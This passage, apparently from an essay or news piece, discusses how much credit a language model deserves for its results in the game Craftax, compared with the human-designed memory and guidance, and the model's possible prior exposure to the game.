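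The people who designed the memory and the guidance deserve part of the credit for that result, much as the people who wrote AlphaZero's search deserve part of the credit for its strength. The language model may also well have read about Craftax, which researchers published in 2024, or about similar games. Reed would presumably add that AI companies can let their models practise on a game like this because it has a fixed score.
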